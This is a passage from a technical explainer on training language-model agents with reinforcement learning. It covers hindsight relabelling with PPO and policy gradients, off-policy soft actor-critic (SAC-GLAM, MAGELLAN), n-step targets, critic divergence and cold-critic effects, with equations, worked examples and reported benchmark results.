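The policy gradient, by contrast, averages over the actions that the current policy would take *given the goal in the prompt*. In the example, the agent chose its commands while its prompt asked for a mouse and then a rose. With only the rose in the prompt, the same model would have given those commands other probabilities, perhaps these:

| Command | Probability under the old goal | Probability under "Grow blue rose" | Ratio |
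|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the water | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Grasp the water | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| Go to the blue rose | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Release the water | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| All four | 0.015 | 0.27 | 18 |

Both columns come from the same weights, so the policy lag is zero. Even so, the agent would produce this episode 18 times as often when given the new goal as when given the old one.

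PPO handles this badly. If it divides by the stored probabilities, all four ratios start above its upper limit of 1.2. When the advantages are positive, as they should be for a success, clipping removes every command from the gradient and PPO learns nothing from the episode. The program could instead recompute the old probabilities with the new goal in the prompt. All the ratios would then start at 1, but only because PPO would treat the episode as if the agent had been trying to grow the rose all along. It would give the same weight to an episode in which the agent wandered the whole scene and happened to water the rose at the end, even though an agent trying to grow the rose would rarely do that.

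The mismatch gets worse when an agent writes out its reasoning. Before walking to the water, it may have written that it would deal with the mouse afterwards. An agent whose prompt mentions only the rose would almost never write that, so the tokens in that sentence could have ratios close to zero even if the command that follows is good.

### Can on-policy methods relabel?

The robotics paper *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) called HER's data "extremely off-policy" and listed the combination of HER with PPO as an open problem. It is sometimes said that on-policy methods cannot relabel at all, but there was already a counterexample. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight policy gradients*, derived an exact gradient for relabelled episodes. For an episode that the agent generated while pursuing goal $g$, the gradient is

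$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g)}\Big[\sum_{g'} p(g') \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g') \sum_{t' > t} \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{t'-1} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k, g')}{\pi(a_k \mid s_k, g)}\Big)\, r(s_{t'}, g')\Big],$$

where $p(g')$ is how often the environment sets goal $g'$. The sum covers every possible goal, but goals that the episode never met earn no reward and drop out. The product is the same kind of weight that the previous section used for old data, with two goals in place of two policies. In the rose example it equals 18.

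This estimator has the same weakness. Rauber and colleagues found learning with it unstable, probably because of its variance. They switched to a version that divides each weight by the total weight in the batch, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias. The table gives this version's average score over all of training, with 16 episodes per batch. Reaching a goal sooner earns a higher score.

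| Task | Ordinary policy gradient | Hindsight policy gradient | Hindsight policy gradient compared with Q-learning plus HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping 8 bits | 3.44 | 4.72 | About equal |
| Flipping 16 bits | 0.00 | 7.39 | Slightly better |
| Empty room | 10.96 | 16.83 | Faster but less stable |
| Four rooms | 6.12 | 8.75 | Much worse |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6.92 | 6.80 | Worse |
| Pushing a block with a robot arm | 4.42 | 13.15 | Much better |

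Relabelling helped on every task except Ms. Pac-Man, where the program used only three of up to 28 achieved goals per episode to save computation. The comparison with HER is less clear because Q-learning with HER learned nothing on the block-pushing task. Rauber and colleagues suspect poor settings, since Andrychowicz and colleagues had succeeded on a similar task with DDPG. These episodes lasted at most 50 steps, whereas a language agent's episode can run to thousands of tokens.

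Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Trust Region Policy Optimization*, added the same product to TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. They report better results than HER on six of seven benchmarks, and warn that learning diverges if the algorithm uses relabelled data without this correction.

That warning turned out to be too general. Crowder, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Experience Replay Accelerates Proximal Policy Optimization*, left out the correction. They relabelled PPO's fresh batches with the "final" strategy and recomputed the old probabilities under the new goal, so that the ratios started near 1. In their test task, a predator had 20 steps to intercept its prey in a simulated box, under 12 combinations of prey behaviour and starting position. PPO with HER had a higher median return than soft actor-critic, with or without HER, in 10 of the 12, and learned fastest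 in clock time in 11. The researchers had shrunk soft actor-critic's networks to match PPO's, which may have held it back.

PPO with HER failed on harder problems. The only robot-arm task it learned was moving the gripper to a given point. Crowder and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained arm rarely touches the block it is meant to move. HER then moves the goal to where the block already is, so the algorithm rewards the arm for leaving the block alone. An off-policy algorithm can keep the few episodes in which the block moved and learn from them many times, but PPO soon discards them.

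Training also became less stable as the predator improved. A skilled policy gives most of its probability to a few actions, so an action that suits one goal may have almost no probability under another, which makes the ratios extreme. This could be a serious problem for language models, because a pre-trained model often gives almost all of the probability to a single token from the start.

### Lucky outcomes and too many successes

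An off-policy critic can learn from an action regardless of why the agent took it. But HER also chooses the goal based on the outcome, which creates a separate bias when the environment is random.

Suppose that watering the rose made it grow only one time in four. With the "final" strategy, an episode gets the goal "Grow blue rose" only if the rose grew. In the relabelled data, watering therefore works every time. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the size of the distortion. In simplified form, the probability of the next situation $s'$ in the relabelled data is

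$$P_{\text{HER}}(s' \mid s,a,g') = \frac{P(g' \mid s')}{P(g' \mid s,a)}\; P(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $P(g' \mid \cdot)$ is the chance that HER will pick goal $g'$. If $s'$ is the situation in which the rose has grown, the fraction is $1/0.25 = 4$, which turns a true probability of 0.25 into 1.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that HER has no such bias in a deterministic environment where every goal is reachable. They also show how severe the bias can be in a stochastic environment by adding an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. The action is nearly useless for reaching any particular goal, but wherever the agent lands, HER records the jump as a successful way of getting there. The agent therefore learns to choose that action every time.

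The bias also affects more ordinary tasks. Schramm and colleagues used HER to train a simulated car, which learned to run red lights because the relabelled data made the danger look smaller than it was. In another test, a robot threw a ball at a target, and half the time a wind could blow the ball off course. HER had a success rate of 55%, compared with 75% for their corrected version. The correction learns how likely each future goal is and reweights the critic's training steps accordingly. It needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. Language agents often work in random environments too, where a web page may fail to load or a search may return different results the next day.

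HER also produces too many successes. In the experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, performance fell when $k$ exceeded 8, because very little of the buffer still had its original goals. PPO has a similar problem. *Maximum Entropy Hindsight Experience Replay* (Crowder, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the predator game, controlled the share of successes in each batch by adding artificial failures, episodes relabelled with random goals. Shares between 50% and 70% generally worked best. At 60%, the best median success rate in each condition averaged 99%. When every episode in the batch was a success, the agent came close to a perfect success rate in at most one of the 12 conditions. Turning HER off once the agent succeeded in half of its episodes also worked, and roughly halved the training time.

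### Who says what the agent achieved?

For a robot arm moving a box, the new goal is the box's position, which a program can read from the simulator. Relabelling is nearly as easy in Playground-Text because goals follow a fixed pattern and the game's state shows what has grown. Gaven and colleagues used HER with soft actor-critic there. Goals for an agent that browses websites or edits code follow no such pattern. Relabelling its attempts requires working out what it achieved, writing that as an instruction a user might give, and checking that the episode satisfies the instruction. Recent systems use other language models for this work.

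ECHO, a 2025 system by Hu and colleagues, avoids the on-policy problem by not training the model. It stores hindsight in a text memory that the agent reads during later tasks, so no weights change and there is no gradient to bias. According to *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), the language model may rewrite both the goal and the intermediate steps before storing an episode. A rewritten step may never have happened, so the agent may be relying on a plan that the environment would not have allowed.

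Ding's own system changes only the goal, and uses the result as training data. In his example, an agent compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit in its instructions. It has failed, but the same search would be a perfectly good answer to a request with a higher limit. AgentHER relabels such failures in four stages:

1. A classifier discards episodes with serious errors, such as invented observations.
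2. A program or language model lists what the agent actually achieved.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new goal to fit, and a separately trained model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks it against the episode. If either gives it a low score, GPT-4o-mini tries again, up to three attempts in all.
4. The program saves the accepted episodes as training examples.

The system accepted about 72% of 3,000 failures on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and 76% of 5,000 on ToolBench, which tests calls to online services. Human raters judged 97.1% of the accepted WebArena goals correct, compared with 94.1% when a single model both wrote and checked them. Relabelling 3,000 episodes cost $2.98.

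Ding then fine-tuned four models and tested them on tasks he had kept out of the training data. Adding the relabelled failures raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone. It also raised them by 12 to 18 points over training on the same failures with their original goals, so the gain did not come merely from having more text. AgentHER was at least 3 points ahead of a version of ECHO that turned rewritten episodes into training data, but this is weak evidence about ECHO's original design, which uses the episodes as memory.

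AgentHER can use any model's episodes because supervised training makes the recorded text more likely and needs no importance ratios. GPT-3.5-turbo generated all the episodes it used. However, supervised training also teaches the model to copy the detours in an accepted episode. AgentHER can also produce preference data, which trains a model to favour one example over another. But each pair contains the same episode under the new goal and under the old one, so the model still does not learn which of two actions was better.

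### Relabelling during online reinforcement learning

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relabels failures during GRPO training. It trains vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. One robot was told to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there instead.

When a group of eight attempts has an average reward below 0.8, the method picks one of the failures and passes its video to a vision-language model. The model writes an instruction describing what the robot did, or reports that the robot did nothing of interest. It then judges all eight attempts against the new instruction and gives each a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 marking an uncertain judgement. GRPO computes advantages from these rewards as usual.

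Scoring the whole group partly solves the problems described above. Some of the eight attempts usually fail the new instruction too, so the successes can be compared with failures. Scoring them all should also reduce the bias towards lucky outcomes. If four robots try the same risky throw and one succeeds, the other three count as failures. Some bias remains because the instruction was written to fit an attempt that had succeeded.

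The change of instruction still makes the data off-policy. Xu and colleagues computed the exact correction weights from Rauber and colleagues on their own rollouts and found a median of $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$. About one weight in six was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, and the largest tenth made up 69% of the total. Training with these weights did worse than ordinary GRPO. They therefore kept only the ratio for the current step, with the new instruction in the numerator and the old one in the denominator, which had a median of 0.94. This leaves the same kind of bias as PPO's single-token ratio does on old data.

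On simulated tasks that differed from the model's training demonstrations, the biased version needed 6 training steps to match the level GRPO reached after about 30, with the same number of rollouts per step. GRPO could use only 20–40% of its groups, because in the rest nearly all the attempts had the same reward. Relabelling raised the share of usable groups to 70–80%. On a real robot arm, relabelling raised success at putting a green container in a bowl from 0% to 56% within 160 rollouts, while GRPO reached 22%, though this was only one task.

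Several controls suggest that the new instructions were responsible. Random rewards and rewordings of the original instruction helped little. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups, success at closing a microwave door fell from 94% to 0%. Taking more gradient steps on each batch did not close the gap either. Imitating the relabelled episodes, which is closer to what AgentHER does, reached only 1.5% on one set of tasks after 20 steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for the full method.

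These results show that on-policy methods can relabel. But the method of Xu and colleagues discards each batch, including the relabelled failures, after only two passes. If the robot moves the tape in its first hour of training, that episode is no longer available in the second hour, when a different goal might have made it useful again.

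## How does an off-policy critic let a language-model agent reuse its experience?

An off-policy critic can learn from any recorded step, whichever policy took it, so a step can stay useful for thousands of updates. In SAC-GLAM, Gaven and colleagues trained a language model this way, and it needed fewer steps in the game than one trained with PPO. The method's weak point is the critic, which learns partly from its own estimates, and these can become very inaccurate when it trains on old data.

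### Why a one-step target needs no importance ratio

The value of an action under a policy $\pi$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r + \gamma \sum_b \pi(b \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',b)\ \Big|\ s,a\Big].$$

The average on the right is taken only over the reward $r$ and next situation $s'$ that the environment produces after action $a$ in situation $s$. Every recorded step is a fair sample of these, whichever policy chose $a$. The policy appears only in the sum over the next actions $b$, where the program uses the current policy's probabilities, which it can compute at any time.

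The critic takes the stored action $a$ as an input, so it learns the same value for $a$ whether the old policy chose that action in 80% of cases or 2%. The old policy's choices only affect how often the critic trains on it.

In the earlier example, where the agent fed the mouse and then wandered off, PPO penalized the feeding for the wandering. An off-policy critic evaluates the feeding step alone. If it now values the situation after the feeding at 0.91, the target for feeding the mouse is $0 + 0.99 \times 0.91 = 0.90$. The wandering is stored in the buffer as separate steps and lowers only the values of the commands that led the agent astray.

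*Importance Sampling based Exploration in Q Learning* (2021) describes two cases that do need a correction. The first is when the program also distorts the environment's randomness, as HER does when it picks goals to fit lucky outcomes. The second is when the target covers more than one step.

A target without ratios is still only as accurate as the critic's values for the next situation. If the buffer holds no example of a command in that situation, the critic can only estimate the command's value from similar cases, and the target includes that estimate.

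### Soft actor-critic with a list of actions

Soft actor-critic (SAC) began as a method for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. Christodoulou (2019), in *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings*, adapted it to agents that choose from a list. It is "soft" because it rewards the agent for keeping its options open as well as for succeeding. The measure of openness is the policy's **entropy**, $\mathcal{H} = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is zero when the agent always chooses the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The **entropy coefficient** $\alpha$ sets how much this counts relative to reward. The value of a situation becomes

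$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

The algorithm draws a batch of steps from the replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$ and reduces three losses. The critic's loss is its squared distance from the one-step target:

$$J_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a) - (r + \gamma \bar{V}(s'))\big)^2\Big].$$

The actor's loss falls as the policy moves towards actions with a high $Q$, subject to the entropy bonus:

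$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big(\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The third loss adjusts $\alpha$ so that the entropy stays near a chosen target $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$:

$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\alpha\,(\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) - \bar{\mathcal{H}})\big].$$

The bar over $V$ in the critic's loss denotes a **target network**, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly than the original, which keeps the target from shifting sharply with every update. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, because an actor trained to maximize one critic's estimates will learn to choose actions that the critic overrates.

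### One update with two commands

Suppose the goal is "Grow blue rose" and the buffer holds a step in which the agent grasped the water and got a reward of 0. In the next situation, the agent is holding the water. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only two commands are legal there and that $\alpha = 0.1$:

| Command | Current probability | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Go to blue lion | 0.7 | 0.2 |
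| Go to blue rose | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The first step updates the critic. The average $Q$ is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.38$. The entropy of a 0.7–0.3 split is 0.611, which adds a bonus of 0.061, so $V = 0.441$. The target for grasping the water is $0 + 0.99 \times 0.441 = 0.437$. If the critic's previous estimate for that command was 0.30, the update raises it toward 0.437.

Next comes the actor, in the situation where the agent already holds the water. A language model turns raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so we can ask how the loss changes with each command's score. The gradient is

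$$\frac{\partial J_\pi}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a \mid s)\big[\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q(s,a) + V(s)\big],$$

which is $+0.144$ for the lion and $-0.144$ for the rose. A gradient step of size 1 on these scores lowers the lion's score and raises the rose's by that amount, and the probability of going to the rose rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

The actor's calculation doesn't use the action the agent took next in the old episode. Even if the agent walked to the lion, the actor still shifts towards the rose. PPO could strengthen the second command only after the agent had tried it and done well. The actor's loss also needs no importance ratio, since it sums over both commands using their current probabilities. The loss still reflects the buffer's mix of situations, an error that many successful off-policy methods leave uncorrected, as noted earlier.

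If these values of $Q$ stayed fixed, repeated updates would bring the policy to $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. The agent would then go to the rose 99.8% of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 77% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$.

The last step adjusts $\alpha$. Christodoulou sets the target entropy at 98% of the maximum, which is 0.679 for two commands. The current entropy of 0.611 is below this target, so $\alpha$ rises slightly. A competent agent needs a much lower target, because an entropy of 0.679 corresponds to a nearly uniform split of about 58 to 42 between the commands.

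### A mixed record on Atari

SAC works well on robots, but its results are mixed when the agent chooses from a list of actions. Christodoulou compared a discrete version with Rainbow, a strong variant of Q-learning, on 20 Atari games after 100,000 steps each. SAC did better on ten of the games, with a median score difference of −1%, although its settings were untuned and Rainbow's were heavily tuned. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) later found in *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* that the discrete version underestimates $Q$ and trains unstably.

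Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, blame the entropy bonus in the critic's target. When they removed the bonus from the target but kept it in the actor's loss, scores improved substantially across 20 Atari games.

This bonus could matter for an agent with sparse rewards. With eight equally likely commands the entropy is 2.08, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ each future step of random behaviour adds about 0.2 to the value. Five such steps add about as much as completing the task. Without the bonus, the critic would estimate success alone, and $V$ in the worked example would be 0.38 instead of 0.441.

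The weakness does not seem inherent to actors that choose from a list of actions. In *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a discrete form of SAC to BBF, a leading Atari agent designed to learn from little play, and raised its overall score from 1.045 to 1.088.

### Longer targets bring the old policy back

One-step targets are slow to spread news of a reward. After an agent succeeds on its eighth command, the first update raises the value of the eighth command only. The seventh learns from the eighth at the next pass, and so on back to the start. An $n$-step target speeds this up by including several recorded rewards before it consults the critic. For $n = 3$, it is

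$$\sum_{i=0}^{2} \gamma^i\, r_{t+i} \;+\; \gamma^3\, V(s_{t+3}).$$

The reward now reaches the first of the eight commands in three passes instead of eight.

However, the path from $s_{t+1}$ to $s_{t+3}$ depends on two further actions, $a_{t+1}$ and $a_{t+2}$, which the old policy chose. In the mouse example, the three-step target for feeding includes two steps of wandering. If the critic values the situation after those steps at 0.85, the target is $0.97 \times 0.85 = 0.82$, when the correct value is 0.90. This is much closer than the full return of 0, but later mistakes still lower the target for feeding the mouse.

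Łyskawa, Lewandowski and Wawrzyński (2025), in *SACn*, write the correction for an $n$-step target as

$$\omega_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\pi(a_{t+i} \mid s_{t+i})}{\mu(a_{t+i} \mid s_{t+i})}.$$

For $n = 1$ the product is empty and equals 1, so one-step targets need no ratio. For $n = 3$ it has two factors, which relabelling can make large even when the data is fresh. In the earlier table of commands under two goals, the ratio was 1.6 for grasping the water and 3.0 for going to the rose, so the three-step target for the first command, going to the water, should get a weight of $1.6 \times 3.0 = 4.8$.

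When Łyskawa and colleagues measured such ratios during ordinary SAC training on simulated robots, some were too large for the computer to represent. Their method caps the weights, by default at the 75th percentile of each batch. It clearly beat one-step SAC on three of five robot tasks and roughly matched it on the other two.

Many practitioners skip the correction. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this makes it unclear which policy's values the critic is learning, since the target mixes the old policy's actions with the current policy's. Even so, skipping it often works well. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues enlarged the replay buffers of two Atari agents from one million steps to ten million. Rainbow, which uses uncorrected $n$-step targets, improved by 29%, while the older DQN, which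 uses one-step targets, improved by 0.1%. Of the components that differ between the two agents, the $n$-step target was the one that made a larger buffer useful.

### How a critic can diverge

The other danger, which exists even with one-step targets, is that a critic may diverge when it combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto call this combination the **deadly triad** in their standard textbook. **Function approximation** means that the critic computes values from shared weights, as a neural network does, instead of storing each value separately.

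van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate it with a tiny example. There are two situations, the first leads to the second, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The critic has a single weight $w$. It values the first situation at $w$ and the second at $2w$. If the training data contains only the step out of the first situation, the change in $w$ is proportional to

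$$\gamma \cdot 2w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $0.98w$. If $w$ starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each update increases $w$ by 9.8%, and after 50 updates $w$ exceeds 100. Each update raises the first value towards the second, but because they share a weight, it also raises the second value twice as much.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. If the critic stored the two values separately, raising the first would not change the second. If it learned from full returns, its target would be the true value of 0. With on-policy data, the agent would also visit the second situation several times for each visit to the first, and those updates would pull $w$ back down. A replay buffer removes this last safeguard because its mix of situations no longer matches what the current policy encounters.

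In practice the outcome is usually milder. van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings. No true value in these games could exceed 100, so they counted how often the critic's estimates did. Estimates sometimes passed a million, but they never grew without limit, and they often came back down. Several settings changed the risk:

| Setting | Share of runs with impossible values |
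|---|---|
| Basic Q-learning, all settings | 61% |
| Basic Q-learning, 1-step targets | 94% |
| Basic Q-learning, 10-step targets | 21% |
| Double Q-learning with a target network, all network sizes | about 10% |
| Double Q-learning, uniform replay | 2% |
| Double Q-learning, replay strongly favouring surprising steps | 23% |

Double Q-learning reduces overestimation of action values by using one network to choose the next action and another to score it. SAC's target networks and paired critics serve the same purpose. Agents tended to play worse in runs with impossible value estimates.

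A one-step target avoids the old policy's later actions but relies most on the critic's own estimates. As $n$ increases, the target depends less on the critic and more on the old policy, so using three steps is a compromise between errors from these two sources.

It is uncertain how far the Atari figures apply to language models. With basic Q-learning, larger networks produced impossible values more often, in 67% of runs compared with 53% for small ones, and even the largest network was tiny by today's standards. In a game with a single reward of 1, however, impossible values are easy to spot because no action can be worth more than 1, leaving aside the entropy bonus.

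### How old can the data be?

A critic can learn from very old data because its update doesn't need an importance-sampling ratio. DQN's replay buffer usually holds a million steps, and the oldest come from the policy as it was 250,000 gradient updates earlier.

But a critic can still perform worse when its data is older. Fedus and colleagues varied the age of the data while keeping the buffer at a million steps and the number of gradient updates fixed. When the oldest data was 2.5 million updates old, Rainbow's median score on 14 games was 57% lower than with the standard buffer. When it was only 25,000 updates old, the score was 17% higher. Age doesn't explain the whole difference, because the agents also played different amounts. Keeping the data newer requires replacing old steps faster, so the agent with the newer data played ten times as many steps as the standard one, and the agent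 with the older data played a tenth as many.

The exceptions to the trend were Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games with very rare rewards, where an agent with a large buffer did worse when it kept only recent data. Agents trained only on data from the newest policies seemed unable to find the reward. Rewards are similarly rare for many language agents.

### SAC-GLAM: fitting the method to a language model

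SAC-GLAM uses the actor from GLAM, a method by Carta and colleagues that scores each legal command by its token probabilities. They trained that actor with PPO in BabyAI-Text, a grid world with six commands such as "turn left" and "pick up".

Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 to the successive words "Go", "to" and "blue", and then 0.7 to "lion" and 0.3 to "rose". Multiplying these gives "Go to blue lion" a probability of 0.0084 and "Go to blue rose" 0.0036, so nearly all of the model's probability goes to text that the game would not accept. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.7 and 0.3, the policy in the worked example.

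Scoring commands by their tokens keeps the model's knowledge of language and works with any list of commands. Carta and colleagues considered two alternatives. The model could generate text freely, but the program would then have to match stray answers to legal commands. A new output layer could score every command in a single pass, but it would start with no knowledge of language.

SAC needs a value for each command as well as a probability. GLAM's critic was a $V$, so it scored only the prompt. SAC-GLAM instead adds a **Q-head**, a small network on top of the language model, Flan-T5. Flan-T5's encoder reads the prompt, and its decoder processes the command. The Q-head takes the decoder's last internal state and outputs the command's value. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a later project from the same group, gives the Q-head's size as two layers of 1,024 units.

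Each update requires probabilities and values for all the legal commands in both the recorded situation, for the actor, and the next one, for the critic's target. With eight legal commands per situation, a batch of 256 steps involves about 4,100 pairs of prompt and command.

Four further choices complete the method:

- The Q-head starts out untrained, and its scores would steer a capable model at random, so SAC-GLAM begins with a **warm-up** in which only the critic learns.
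- The critic uses 3-step targets, which bring in the small off-policy error described above.
- The buffer holds 100,000 steps, a quarter of the number in the full training run. By the end, the agent is learning from the last quarter of its experience and has discarded the rest.
- With HER, half of every batch has relabelled goals. This is a cautious share, since the best settings in the original robot-arm experiments made 80% to 89% of the buffer relabelled.

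### The test against PPO

Gaven and colleagues compared the methods in Playground-Text, the game with the mouse and the rose. They trained Flan-T5-base, a model with 248 million parameters, on all 8,470 goals for 400,000 steps, and repeated each run with four random seeds.

| Method | Sample efficiency | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-GLAM without HER | Better than PPO | Slower than PPO |
| SAC-GLAM with HER | Better than PPO | About equal to PPO |

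The first row is the cleaner test of an off-policy critic because neither side relabelled goals. SAC learned more from each step in the game, as expected of a method that reuses its data. But the extra learning took time, and in a fast simulator, collecting new data and training with PPO would have been quicker.

The second row compares SAC with HER against PPO alone, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the off-policy critic. PPO can sometimes benefit from HER too, as in the predator game, so PPO with HER would have been a useful third method to test. The game in the second row is also unusually well suited to relabelling because its goals have two parts.

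Four seeds are enough to show a large difference but not to measure its size precisely. The evidence for individual design choices is weaker. Gaven and colleagues compared different forms of critic with only two seeds, in a simplified version of the environment. The choice of Q-head is therefore a reasonable starting point for other researchers but not an established best practice. They presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, a venue for early results.

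### A later use, and how far the result reaches

MAGELLAN, the main follow-up, studies which goals an agent should practise when there are too many to try them all. It predicts the agent's success rate on each goal, estimates how fast that rate is changing, and favours goals on which the agent is getting better or worse. It uses SAC-GLAM to train the agent.

The environment, Little-Zoo, is another text game built on Playground. The agent chooses from eight actions. For the hardest goals, it must grow a carnivore by watering a plant, feeding the plant to a herbivore and then feeding the herbivore to the carnivore, which takes at least ten commands. Of the 25,000 training goals, 80% are impossible, often for reasons that are not obvious, such as a missing plant two links down the food chain. Only 0.1% involve carnivores.

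After 500,000 episodes, the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of achievable goal. Agents that chose goals at random, or by tracking progress on each goal separately, did not reach that rate in every category. Gaven and colleagues ran each type of agent with eight random seeds, twice as many as in the first SAC-GLAM experiment.

This is good evidence that an off-policy critic can train a small language model for a long time without collapsing, but every agent in the comparison used SAC-GLAM, so it doesn't show whether SAC beats PPO. The published settings list no hindsight relabelling, so the gains came without the component that had made SAC-GLAM competitive in training time.

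The settings show how much old data the method can handle. The buffer grew to 500,000 steps, with one update for every 64 steps. If both figures count steps in the game, the oldest record was about 7,800 updates old. The critic's warm-up lasted only ten updates, and its targets still spanned three steps.

In MAGELLAN, the actor and its critic, the Q-head, share the same LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. In an ablation where the success predictor shared them too, the agent learned more slowly and never mastered the carnivores. Giving the predictor separate adapters solved the problem. The actor and critic might also interfere with each other, but the ablation did not test them with separate adapters.

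There seems to be no independent replication of SAC-GLAM. Yang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that such methods remain unexplored for language models, which suggests that little work has followed.

The positive results therefore come from one research group, one model of 248 million parameters and two closely related text games. Little-Zoo is deterministic and shows the agent everything relevant, which removes two common sources of critic error. The agent does not write out any reasoning in either game.

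The short list of commands matters most, because SAC-GLAM computes the sums in SAC's losses exactly, with one pass through the model per command. Eight commands are few enough to make this practical with a small model. With a hundred commands, the same batch of 256 steps would require more than 50,000 passes, and free text has no list of commands to sum over.

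## What goes wrong when a pre-trained actor meets an untrained critic?

When an actor-critic method trains an agent from scratch, both networks start out random. The critic's scores are meaningless at first, but the actor has no useful behavior to lose. A pre-trained language model already behaves sensibly, and training it on the scores of an untrained critic, or **cold critic**, can undo some of that behavior.

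Suppose a task in the text game takes eight correct commands in a row. A pre-trained model that gets each command right 95% of the time succeeds in 66% of episodes. If a few misguided updates lower its accuracy per command to 70%, it succeeds in only 6%. An agent that picks at random from eight commands succeeds about once in 17 million episodes, so the same updates could hardly lower its success rate. The damage can also sustain itself, because an agent that rarely succeeds gives the critic few rewards to learn from. A replay buffer should reduce this effect by keeping earlier successes.

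Most of the large-scale evidence comes from PPO-style critics, which estimate $V$ and learn from fairly fresh data. SAC-GLAM, which trains an off-policy $Q$, also starts with a critic-only warm-up, but its model is far smaller. How far the large-scale evidence applies to a $Q$-critic depends on how the critic's errors affect the actor.

### From critic error to actor update

Let $e_t$ be the critic's error at step $t$, its prediction minus the true value. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, work out what these errors do to PPO's advantage estimate. With $\gamma = 1$, they change it by

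$$-e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k>t} \lambda^{\,k-t-1} e_k .$$

The first term is the same whichever action the agent takes in $s_t$, so it adds noise but no bias. Unless $\lambda = 1$, the later errors can bias the gradient, because the action affects which situations come next.

Long episodes make this worse, because a fixed $\lambda$ below 1 shrinks the weight of a distant reward and leaves the critic's predictions to determine the early advantages. Two PPO variants from 2025 tackled this problem. As Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, describe them, VC-PPO pretrained the critic and gave the actor and critic separate values of $\lambda$, and VAPO then tied the actor's value to the length $L$ of the response:

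$$\lambda_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

Several recent methods use this rule with $\alpha = 1.5$. For the first token of a long response, the final reward then has a weight of about 51% and the critic's later predictions together have the other 49%, so the critic matters a great deal even when $\lambda$ is very close to 1.

An actor that follows $Q$ is more exposed, as noted earlier. If soft actor-critic's estimate for command $a$ is wrong by $e(a)$, the gradient on that command's score is wrong by

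$$-\pi(a \mid s)\Big[e(a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,e(b)\Big].$$

Errors in the *differences* between the critic's scores for commands directly affect the actor's updates, with no observed return to offset them. An error that is the same for every command cancels out, so an untrained $Q$-critic should do the least harm if its scores start out nearly equal.

### The first updates

Bai and colleagues at JD.com tried to reproduce SAO, a method Hou and colleagues published in July 2026. SAO relies on a pretrained critic that is not public, so the reproduction, LiSAO, started its critic as a copy of the policy, Qwen3-4B, with a new output layer that produces a single number. They trained the model on math problems with a right-or-wrong reward. In one setting the model wrote only text, and in the other it could also call a Python interpreter over up to 16 turns. They trained only the critic for the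 first ten steps.

Ten steps were not enough. When actor updates began, the critic's **explained variance**,

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},$$

was about −3 on text-only mathematics and −5 with the tool. The variance of its errors was thus four and six times the variance of the returns themselves. Predicting the average return every time would have scored zero. The critic reached that level at about step 30 on text and step 36 with the tool.

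On problems from three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, LiSAO trailed GRPO at step 100 by 9.9 percentage points on text and 6.0 with the tool. By step 500, it trailed by only 1.7 points on text and led by 1.4 with the tool.

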